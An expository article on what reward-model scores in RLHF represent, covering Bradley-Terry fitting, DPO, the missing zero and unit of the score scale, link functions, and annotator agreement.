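# What reward-model scores represent about human preferences

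## How pairwise choices become a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's answer and outputs a number, here called the score. Developers of chat assistants train it on human judgements. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and the training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The developers then train the assistant to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its last stage, the human judgements reach the assistant only through the score, so what the score measures strongly affects what the assistant learns.

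### The pipeline

Most accounts of RLHF follow the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, a language model that only continues text. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test and had them write good answers to prompts. Training on about 13,000 prompts with such answers produced a model that follows instructions. The contractors then ranked answers from the team's models to a second set of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on those rankings. The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The instruction-following model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to produce higher-scoring answers.

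Annotators are the people who compare answers, and each comparison records little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. A reward model trained on this comparison gets the prompt, the two answers and which one was preferred. The data doesn't show whether the annotator chose the second answer for the correct name, the caution or just the fuller sentence.

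The reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the common design, in which developers take the model that already follows instructions and attach a small linear layer. This layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

In the final stage, researchers speak of the assistant as a policy: a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y. Training looks for the policy that maximises

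average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the model that training started from. The second term is the KL penalty. KL (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point. The constant β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

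Lambert describes training pipelines in 2026 with many more stages than InstructGPT's, including reinforcement learning on math and code problems where a program can check the result. Preference training remains the main tool for qualities that can't be checked this way, such as style and tone.

### The formula and the fit

To get from picks to numbers, the fit needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then the probability that an annotator prefers A is

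P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the score gap, r(A) − r(B). Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice.

| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Probability of picking A | Loss if the annotator picked A | Loss if the annotator picked B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
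| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The two right-hand columns show how the frequency of picks determines the gap between scores. Widening the gap in A's favour lowers the loss a little each time an annotator picks A and raises it by much more each time one picks B. If annotators pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, these effects balance at a gap of about 1. In general, the best-fitting gap is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of picks that went to A. A record like the PRISM example contains only one pick per pair, so the network has to estimate that share from picks on other pairs it treats as similar. The gap between two particular answers is therefore always partly an extrapolation.

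The formula also implies that mistakes become extremely rare as the gap between scores grows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because they expected people to slip sometimes however obvious the better option is. This assumption caps the predicted probability at 95% even for an enormous gap. The standard loss for language models has no such cap, so a careless click against a wide gap adds a large loss, which training reduces by pulling the scores closer together.

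### Where the formula comes from

One can simply posit the Bradley-Terry curve, but it also follows from a picture of what happens when someone chooses. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, the chooser's impression of it on a given occasion adds some random noise, and the chooser takes whichever option comes out higher. Let the fixed utilities be the scores. The annotator picks A when

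r(A) + ε_A > r(B) + ε_B

Assume the two noise terms are independent and each follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

Write d for the score gap. The condition for picking A becomes ε_B < ε_A + d. Hold ε_A fixed at some value t. The probability that ε_B falls below t + d is then exp(−exp(−(t + d))), which equals exp(−e^(−d) e^(−t)). Now weight this by the probability density of ε_A at t, which is e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), and integrate over all t:

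P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t) (1 + e^(−d))) dt

Substituting s = e^(−t) turns the right-hand side into the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) over s from zero to infinity. This integral equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

If annotators' judgments had no noise, the better answer would win every time, however small its lead, and the picks would carry no information about the size of that lead. The fit recovers the gap relative to the noise, so the noise supplies the unit (the scale's zero and unit are conventions). A standard Gumbel variable has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a score gap of 1 is smaller than the typical noise in an annotator's impression of a single answer.

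The Gumbel distribution is a convenient assumption that doesn't come from studying annotators. Normally distributed noise would give a very similar curve, but without the simple formula. Bradley-Terry can also be derived in other ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from a more general model that treats an answer's quality as random, and recovers Bradley-Terry as a special case under particular distributional assumptions.

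### Fitting the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began with a known result. For any given score r, the policy that does best under the KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating it is expensive, which had made the result hard to use. The trick is to solve the equation for the score:

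r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The policy's implicit score for an answer is β times the log ratio of the policy's probability of that answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels from the gap between their scores, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula uses. One can therefore put the log ratios into the usual loss and adjust the policy itself until they predict the annotators' picks.

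Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made answer A ten times as likely as it was under the starting model and answer B half as likely. The implicit score gap is then 0.1 × (log 10 + log 2), or about 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance that an annotator prefers A. For a 73% chance, the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. The ratio can change this much for long answers because each answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of word fragments, so small changes to each fragment's probability multiply.

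Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that every score function has an equivalent implicit score in this form. The two scores differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, so they predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. In the team's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning it replaced. But DPO still leaves open the question of what the score means. As Liu and colleagues point out, it is still a maximum likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model, and it still assumes that one number per answer can account for people's preferences.

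### A short history

The mathematics for turning pairwise choices into scores predates chatbots by about ninety years. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment", a method for scaling things that people can compare but not measure directly. His subjects compared pairs of weights and handwriting specimens, and he later applied the method to statements about capital punishment. He assumed that a person's impression of each stimulus fluctuates, and he inferred the distance between two stimuli from how often one was chosen over the other. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed how to estimate players' strengths from a tournament in which not everyone has played everyone else. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the same model in 1952 for paired comparisons in statistics, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived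 it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

Christiano and colleagues used the model in deep reinforcement learning. Their annotators compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds over each choice. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for an experiment. Christiano and colleagues likened the resulting scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts who will win. Score gaps convert directly to Elo gaps, with one point of score equal to about 174 Elo points. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train models to follow general instructions. Their annotators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters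 to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. ChatGPT was trained with a slightly modified version of the same method.

### Four things the score might measure

Thurstone's scale for the weights measured perceived heaviness, and Zermelo's measured playing strength. Both men had some independent idea of what they were measuring. It is less clear what a reward model's score measures. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists some of what goes into that single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. The score could stand for at least four things that are easy to confuse: order, strength of preference, agreement among people, and welfare. Later sections test each of them.

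An ordinal score only ranks answers, like finishing positions in a race. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the differences also have meaning, as they do with finishing times. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to get the order right, so any transformation of the true reward that preserves the ranking will work. This is correct for a system that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. But in training with a KL penalty, the best policy depends on exp(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. For example, suppose the starting model finds three answers equally likely and β is 1. If the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the best policy gives the top answer 67% of the time. If they are 0, 1 and 10, the ranking is the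 same, but that figure rises to more than 99.9%. Standard RLHF therefore uses the score as a cardinal quantity, whether or not the data support that.

If the gaps between scores carry meaning, they reflect how often people pick one answer over another, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it. An answer with a glaring typo may lose nearly every comparison to a clean copy of itself, though hardly anyone minds the typo much. Two pieces of medical advice may split annotators evenly because a layperson cannot tell them apart, even though it matters a great deal which one a patient follows. Some interfaces ask how much better an answer is, and Lambert mentions an eight-point scale in early work on Anthropic's Claude, but almost everyone reduces such ratings to a winner and a loser before the fit. In economics, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a cardinal scale from consistent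 choices between gambles. Annotators do not choose between gambles, and Lambert doubts that their preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions in any case.

A gap of 2 can also arise when every annotator is perfectly consistent. If 88 people in 100 always prefer A and the other 12 always prefer B, the pooled choices look the same as those of one person who chooses A 88% of the time. The gap would then measure how many people prefer A, as a vote does. The basic model excludes this interpretation because, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences.

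Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, has the least direct connection to the data. The InstructGPT contractors mostly judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, so the person choosing an answer was usually not the person it would affect. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

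## What the comparisons fix about the scale and what they leave open

If annotators compared every pair of answers to every prompt without limit, the data would completely determine some properties of the score. Statisticians call these properties identified. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this standard to reward learning. A model of choice meets it if an infinite, exhaustive set of comparisons contains enough information to infer a reward that leads to behaviour equivalent to that produced by the true reward. Real datasets are far smaller, but the standard is still useful for identifying which uncertainties about the score would remain however many comparisons were collected.

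If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, comparisons identify the score gap between two answers to the same prompt, but not a zero point for the scale. Interpreting the gap as an amount of preference requires further assumptions about the size and distribution of the noise in people's choices.

### The missing zero

Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between those answers, so the predicted choices and the loss stay the same. More generally, Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that for any function b(x) of the prompt, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + b(x) imply identical Bradley-Terry probabilities, because b(x) cancels from every gap, as the prompt-only term did in DPO. The fit therefore leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, not just one for the whole scale.

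Suppose a reward model scores an answer about cooking pasta at 4 and an answer about tax law at 1. These scores don't show that the pasta answer is better, because a second model that subtracts 6 from every pasta score fits the data equally well and puts the same answer at −2. Liu and colleagues conclude that one must either normalise the scores or read them only through the comparisons and rankings they imply.

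A trained network still gives each prompt's answers some overall level of score, which depends on the network's initial weights and on how features of the prompt feed into the final layer. Same-prompt comparisons don't correct that level, so no score marks the line between good answers and bad ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* raises this limitation against Bradley-Terry reward models. A developer who makes an assistant withhold any answer scoring below zero is applying a different quality standard to each prompt and doesn't know what any of those standards are.

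Comparisons across prompts would remove this freedom. If annotators judged whether the pasta answer was better, as an answer, than the tax answer, the fit would determine the difference between b(pasta) and b(tax). Sun and Shen tried this by labelling randomly matched answers to different prompts. The resulting reward models picked better answers than models trained on the usual same-prompt pairs, and the gain was largest where the two answers to a prompt had been close in quality. But the labels came from another reward model, which already scored every answer to every prompt. Whether people could make such judgements consistently remains open.

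The same limit applies to whole topics. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparing utilities is meaningful only for items, or features of items, that are linked by similar comparisons in the training data. If annotators compared poems only with other poems, their choices provide no information about how a poem's score relates to a computer program's.

### The unit is the size of the noise

Since the noise supplies the unit, every fitted gap is a ratio. Let u(A) and u(B) be the utilities of two answers to an annotator, and let s be the scale of the Gumbel noise in the annotator's impressions. Then

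P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/s))

The standard fit sets s to 1, so what it recovers is (u(A) − u(B))/s.

Suppose two annotators both prefer A by a true utility gap of 2. The careful one, with s = 1, picks A 88% of the time, and the fitted gap is 2. The hurried one, with s = 2, picks A only 73% of the time, and the fitted gap is 1. Someone who sees only the hurried annotator's choices, however many, can't tell them from those of a careful annotator whose true gap is 1.

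If s were the same for every prompt, this would hardly matter, because the choice of unit doesn't affect which of two differences in utility is larger. But the noise can vary between prompts. Annotators may choose reliably between two answers to an arithmetic question and erratically between two essays on monetary policy. The fitted score is then u(x, y)/s(x) + b(x), and one point represents more utility on the essay prompt than on the arithmetic prompt.

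The share of pairs that annotators order correctly doesn't determine how noisy their judgments are either. In an analysis that assumes normally distributed quality, Sun and Shen show that this share depends on the product of the annotators' precision and the spread of quality among the answers. If the share rises from one batch of data to the next, the annotators may have become more precise or the answers may have become more varied in quality.

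Matters get worse if the noise can differ from pair to pair and annotators also have leanings unrelated to quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log odds of picking answer i over answer j as

β_ij (v_i − v_j) + η_ij

where v is the reward, β_ij is how much attention the annotator gives to the difference, and η_ij is a default lean. It then proves that for any rewards whatsoever, and any attention multipliers that aren't negative, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Take a pair where annotators pick A 73% of the time, so that the log odds are about 1. All of the following fit:

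| Reward of A minus reward of B | Attention | Default lean towards A | Log odds of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the last row, B is the better answer but annotators choose A, perhaps because it looks more thorough at a glance. So the comparisons no longer identify even the order of the answers. A larger network, a Bayesian prior or more labels of the same kind can't fix this on their own. The result is for a worst case, in which every pair can have its own default with no pattern across pairs. Requiring the defaults to depend on something visible, such as length, would rule out many of the alternatives.

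### The assumed shape of the noise

Statisticians call the curve that turns a gap into a probability a link function. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, and Thurstone's model uses the normal one. The table shows the gaps that different curves assign to the same share of picks. The last column uses the logistic curve but assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random 10% of the time. Each scale is stretched so that 73% corresponds to a gap of 1, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison.

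| Share picking A | Logistic | Normal | Logistic with 10% random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 94% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | no finite gap |

The choice of curve hardly matters for moderate majorities, but for lopsided ones it changes how many times larger one gap is than another. The last column has no entry at 99% because random picks cap the share at 95%.

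Comparisons can test the curve, though not the zero or the unit. If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that they pick A over C 88% of the time. The normal curve predicts 89%, and the curve that assumes some picks are random predicts 86%. But telling 88% from 89% with any confidence would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C, and reward-model datasets usually compare a given pair once or not at all.

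One response is to estimate the link function from the data along with the scores, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does. Another is to avoid relying on it. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that the wrong link function can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy trained on them, and develops methods that learn the policy directly with the link left unknown. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) estimates only the sign of the reward difference, using a majority vote to decide which of two policies is better, on the grounds that recovering the numerical reward without a known link function is difficult and may be impossible.

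### One label per pair

So far the share of annotators who pick A has been treated as known, but in practice nobody knows it. Sun and Shen contrast reward modelling with chatbot leaderboards, which also use Bradley-Terry scores. One leaderboard ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A reward model's training set typically has N/2 comparisons for N answers, so each answer is compared only once.

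For one of these pairs alone, A won the only comparison, so the observed share is 100% and the best-fitting gap is infinite. The loss is about 0.0025 at a gap of 6 and keeps falling as the gap widens.

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) explains an old problem in sports statistics. When a competitor never loses, or two groups of competitors never meet, the likelihood has no maximum at any finite set of strengths. According to *ResponseRank*, the condition for a unique fit to a fixed set of items is that the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A collection of isolated pairs fails this condition everywhere.

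The usual remedies are to penalise large strengths, which is called ridge regularisation, or to add invented results to the real ones. Suppose A has beaten B once, and a statistician adds k invented wins for each. The best-fitting gap is then log((1 + k)/k), which is 1.1 if k is 0.5, 2.4 if k is 0.1, and 4.6 if k is 0.01. The real result determines the sign of the gap, but its size depends on the statistician's choice of k.

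When a reward model treats several pairs as similar, disagreement among their labels helps limit the score gaps. But a flexible enough network can learn to tell the pairs apart and widen each gap in the direction of that pair's label. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a term to the training objective that restrains the gap as the probability approaches 1. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

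The experiments in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* suggest that having too few comparisons can hurt predictions more than using the wrong curve. The new model, which fits a flexible curve, predicted held-out comparisons better than plain Bradley-Terry in many cases, but when comparisons were few, this was probably because the plain model had severely overfitted. The flexible curve also overfitted when updated too many times, so the researchers chose the number of updates by cross-validation. Two teams training reward models on the same preference data can therefore end up with scores in different units if they use different stopping rules.

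Sun and Shen prove that a neural network's score gaps converge to the true gaps as the number of comparisons grows, even when each answer appears only once. The proof assumes that choices follow the logistic curve, that the true reward varies smoothly with a numerical representation of the text, and that very lopsided pairs are rare. The last assumption matters because a small error in the estimated probability p that one answer is preferred becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the gap, so the widest gaps are the least reliable. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%.

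### Which uses depend on the missing parts

Whether a change to the scale would alter the result depends on how the developer uses the score, as the table shows.

| Use of the score | Different zero for each prompt | Different unit for each prompt | Same order, different spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n answers | No | No | No |
| Training on scores standardised within each prompt | No | No | Yes |
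| Training with a KL penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing assistants by average score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rejecting answers below a fixed score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Start with the comparison of assistants. Two scores r and r′ put all policies in the same order of average score if and only if

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x)

with a single positive number a for all prompts. One direction is easy. The change multiplies every policy's average by a and adds the average of b(x), which is the same for every policy because all of them face the same prompts. So the missing zero is harmless here.

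If the unit of the scores varies by prompt, a reward model can rank the answers to every prompt correctly and still give the worse assistant a higher average score. Suppose two prompts are equally common. Assistant P gives the better answer to the first by 2 units of utility, and assistant Q gives the better answer to the second by 3, so Q is ahead by 0.5 on average. Now suppose the noise scale is 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The fitted gaps are the utility gaps divided by the noise scale, or 2 and 1.5, which puts P ahead by 0.25 on average.

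The formula is a special case of a theorem for systems that take many steps, which Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their theorem also allows two other kinds of change, which move reward between successive states without affecting which policy is better. For an assistant that gives one answer and stops, these reduce to the term b(x). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the theorem to show when it is safe to infer a reward from observed behaviour. If the model of how the behaviour arises is right, standard methods recover a reward that orders policies correctly. In the example above, the model of the annotators was wrong because it assumed the same noise on both prompts.

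Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is much less sensitive to the scale of the scores because it depends only on their order. Let C be the share of the assistant's possible answers to the prompt that score lower than a given answer. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, ignoring ties, selection multiplies the given answer's probability by n·C^(n−1). With n = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely and one at the median half as likely. The scores affect this result only through C, which stays the same under any change that preserves their order.

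Sun and Shen used this setting to test their claim that only the order has to be right, a property they call order consistency. They compared Bradley-Terry models with a simpler classifier, which looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, with the log odds as the score. Their more than 12,000 runs covered six versions of three open language models, two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and between 5,000 and 40,000 labels. Existing reward models stood in for the true reward and supplied the labels, with simulated noise that made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. Sun and Shen evaluated each trained model by having it pick the best of 500 answers and measuring the gain in the true reward.

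The classifiers generally did better, and their lead held up as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated annotators followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry model had exactly the right link function, yet it still did worse in most conditions. This is good evidence that a model can recover a useful order without getting the gaps right, but not that gaps don't matter in training, because picking the best of 500 depends only on order. Sun and Shen chose that test partly because 12,000 runs of reinforcement learning would have been impractical.

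Their theoretical guarantee is also limited. Under it, a model that agrees with almost all the noisy labels will mostly agree with the true order. Setting both of the guarantee's error parameters to 5% requires the model to match 99.75% of labels, and the guarantee then covers at most 75% of pairs. No model can match that many labels when even 5% of them are random mistakes.

Training with a KL penalty depends on the reward's unit, because the best policy depends on exp(r/β) (b(x) drops out). Doubling the noise everywhere therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and a developer who tunes β by trial and error corrects for it without noticing. When the noise varies by prompt, no single β corrects for it on every prompt. With β = 1 and a true utility gap of 2, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better answer by 7.4 on a prompt where the noise scale is 1, but only by 2.7 where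 it is 2. For the same utility gap, training changes the assistant less on prompts where annotators were less reliable, which may be sensible even though the developer didn't choose it.

Some training methods replace the reward model's unit with the spread of scores among sampled answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. So do scores of 0, 10 and 20, and so do scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for three nearly identical answers. Standardising the scores this way removes differences in noise between prompts, along with any real differences in how much is at stake.

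There is some direct evidence that the scale of a real reward model varies from prompt to prompt. Balashankar and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's helpfulness data, had it score 100 answers to each of 10 random prompts, and plotted the scores against their ranks. Evenly spread scores would fall on a straight line. For most prompts the points lay well off the line, by amounts that depended on the prompt. The researchers call this miscalibration, but the gaps between scores could still be right, because answers to some prompts may cluster in quality more than answers to others. The plots do show that, for these ten prompts, the same difference in score doesn't always correspond to the same difference in rank.

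Their remedy is to replace the score with C, the share of the starting model's answers that an answer beats, estimated from 100 samples. Compared with other methods at the same distance from the starting model, training on C won more comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness and about as many on summarisation. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human labels on about 77% of pairs. Win rates ignore the margin of each win, so discarding the size of the gaps between answers does little harm on this measure, though it could do a lot elsewhere. For example, if 99 of 100 answers to a medical question are safe and the other recommends a lethal dose, C could rank the lethal answer just one place below an answer that is only clumsy.

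### Fixing the scale from outside

Since comparisons can't supply a zero or a unit, these have to come from some other kind of data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work out how much is needed. In their model each answer has a mean utility r and a standard deviation s, which can differ from answer to answer. With normally distributed utilities, the probability of picking A over B is

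Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Adding a constant to all the means leaves this unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Comparisons alone therefore can't recover both the mean and the variance. If every comparison stays within one prompt, the same calculation allows a different constant and a different multiplier for each prompt.

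Two thresholds are enough to remove this freedom. Suppose that for each answer one also knows how often its utility exceeds a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to those two shares. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the "acceptable" bar is at 0 and the "good" bar is at 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the answer's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A comparison between these two answers would come out even, so it wouldn't reveal the difference in standard deviation. The "good" bar alone wouldn't separate them either, since half of people put each answer above it. The positions of the bars are still a convention, but the same convention now applies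 to every prompt. Asking people how much money the better answer was worth to them could serve a similar purpose.

Existing preference datasets mostly lack labels of this kind, so Fang and colleagues made their own. They took scores from other reward models or ratings from AI judges, centred them on the average, and cut the distribution at two quantiles. In simulations, the method recovered both means and variances. On four datasets in which annotators often disagree, it produced better reward models than the alternatives, and assistants trained on them also improved. The labels carry useful information, but whether they give the scale a meaningful zero depends on their source. A reward model that was itself fitted to same-prompt comparisons has an arbitrary level on each prompt, and cutting its scores at a fixed quantile passes those levels on to the new model. Someone has to judge whether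 each answer is good enough, not just whether it is better than another, to get a threshold that means the same thing for pasta and for tax law.

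## What an annotator's choice records

An annotator's label depends on the instructions, the time available and the options shown, as well as on the annotator's preference. Sometimes the annotator may have no preference at all. Reward-model training treats each label as a noisy measurement of a preference the annotator already holds, so the resulting scores partly reflect the conditions of the task.

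### The task

The InstructGPT contractors had detailed written instructions, training in the task and a shared chat room for questions. The instructions covered conflicts between criteria, such as when a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could pick the compliant answer during labeling and the refusal during evaluation without changing their own views. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional annotators follow such instructions or their own values.

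Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, spent about three minutes on each comparison and declared a tie in 4.9% of cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without, and judged 18% of the pairs to be about the same. Some interfaces don't allow ties. Anthropic's eight-point scale, for instance, has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees no difference still has to choose one answer, and the reward model is fitted to that choice in the same way as any other.

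Developers also decide which criteria and which pairs annotators see. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students read a list of features that a good answer should have, some of them written by Claude 3 Opus, and picked the five that mattered most before choosing between answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues discarded the weaker reports before asking 16 experts to compare long research reports, so the experts mostly saw pairs of similar quality.

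### How often annotators agree

The usual check on labels is to see whether two people given the same pair make the same choice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported discouraging early results from a task with four texts instead of two. When choosing the best text, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing would give 25%.

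Later projects mostly used two-way comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The table includes figures from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which compared chat models, and from *TaP* (2025), which generated preference data automatically and checked a sample against human judgement.

| Year | Source | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
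| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 72–73% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | 73% among training labelers, 77% in a separate group |
| 2023 | *How Far Can Camels Go?* | 72%, with half a point when only one of the two called a tie |
| 2024 | *HREF* | 67% |
| 2024 | *RMB* | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness |
| 2025 | *TaP* | almost 80% |
| 2026 | Lv and colleagues | 71% |

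These rates limit how accurately any reward model can predict an annotator's label, but the limit is usually higher than the agreement rate. Suppose that on every pair a share q of annotators picks the more popular answer. Two annotators then agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

If annotators choose the more popular answer with probability q on every pair, a model that always chooses that answer matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability q. When two annotators agree at a rate a of 73%, q is 84%. But a would also be 73% if all annotators agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, and then no model could match a randomly chosen annotator more than 73% of the time. In general, the highest possible match rate lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

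One result in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* suggests that the true ceiling is near the upper end. Single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from comparisons where people chose at random, taking a majority wouldn't have raised agreement. If every comparison were equally likely to produce disagreement, and the researchers chose in the same way as the labelers, the majority would have agreed with them 78% of the time.

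Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for models, and their own model reached 65.68%. But they tested it against the majority vote of at least three experts. By the reasoning above, the upper bound with three votes per pair could be anywhere between 71% and 92%, so the model may have had much more room to improve than the 71.4% figure implies.

Differences in values between annotators explain some of the disagreement, but people also disagree with their own earlier choices. Ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, which is no higher than the usual agreement between different people. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample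 is small, and the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points.

People can be more consistent when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again with the order reversed. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point.

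Averages over many people can be stable even if individual choices aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data in half at random and estimated the preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was at least 0.966, where 1 is perfect. Averaging cancels errors that vary randomly between people, but a habit most annotators share, such as favouring longer answers, is just as reproducible as a preference about the content.

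### AI systems as annotators

Developers often use AI systems to label pairs because this is much cheaper than paying people. Lambert reports that AI-generated preference data has performed about as well as human data in academic work, although the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

In *TaP*, AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs and with people on up to 90%, while people agreed with each other on almost 80%. The AI judges may simply be less erratic than people, and their higher agreement doesn't require special insight into what people want. When people agree with each other 80% of the time, a judge that always chose the more popular answer could match an individual annotator up to 89% of the time.

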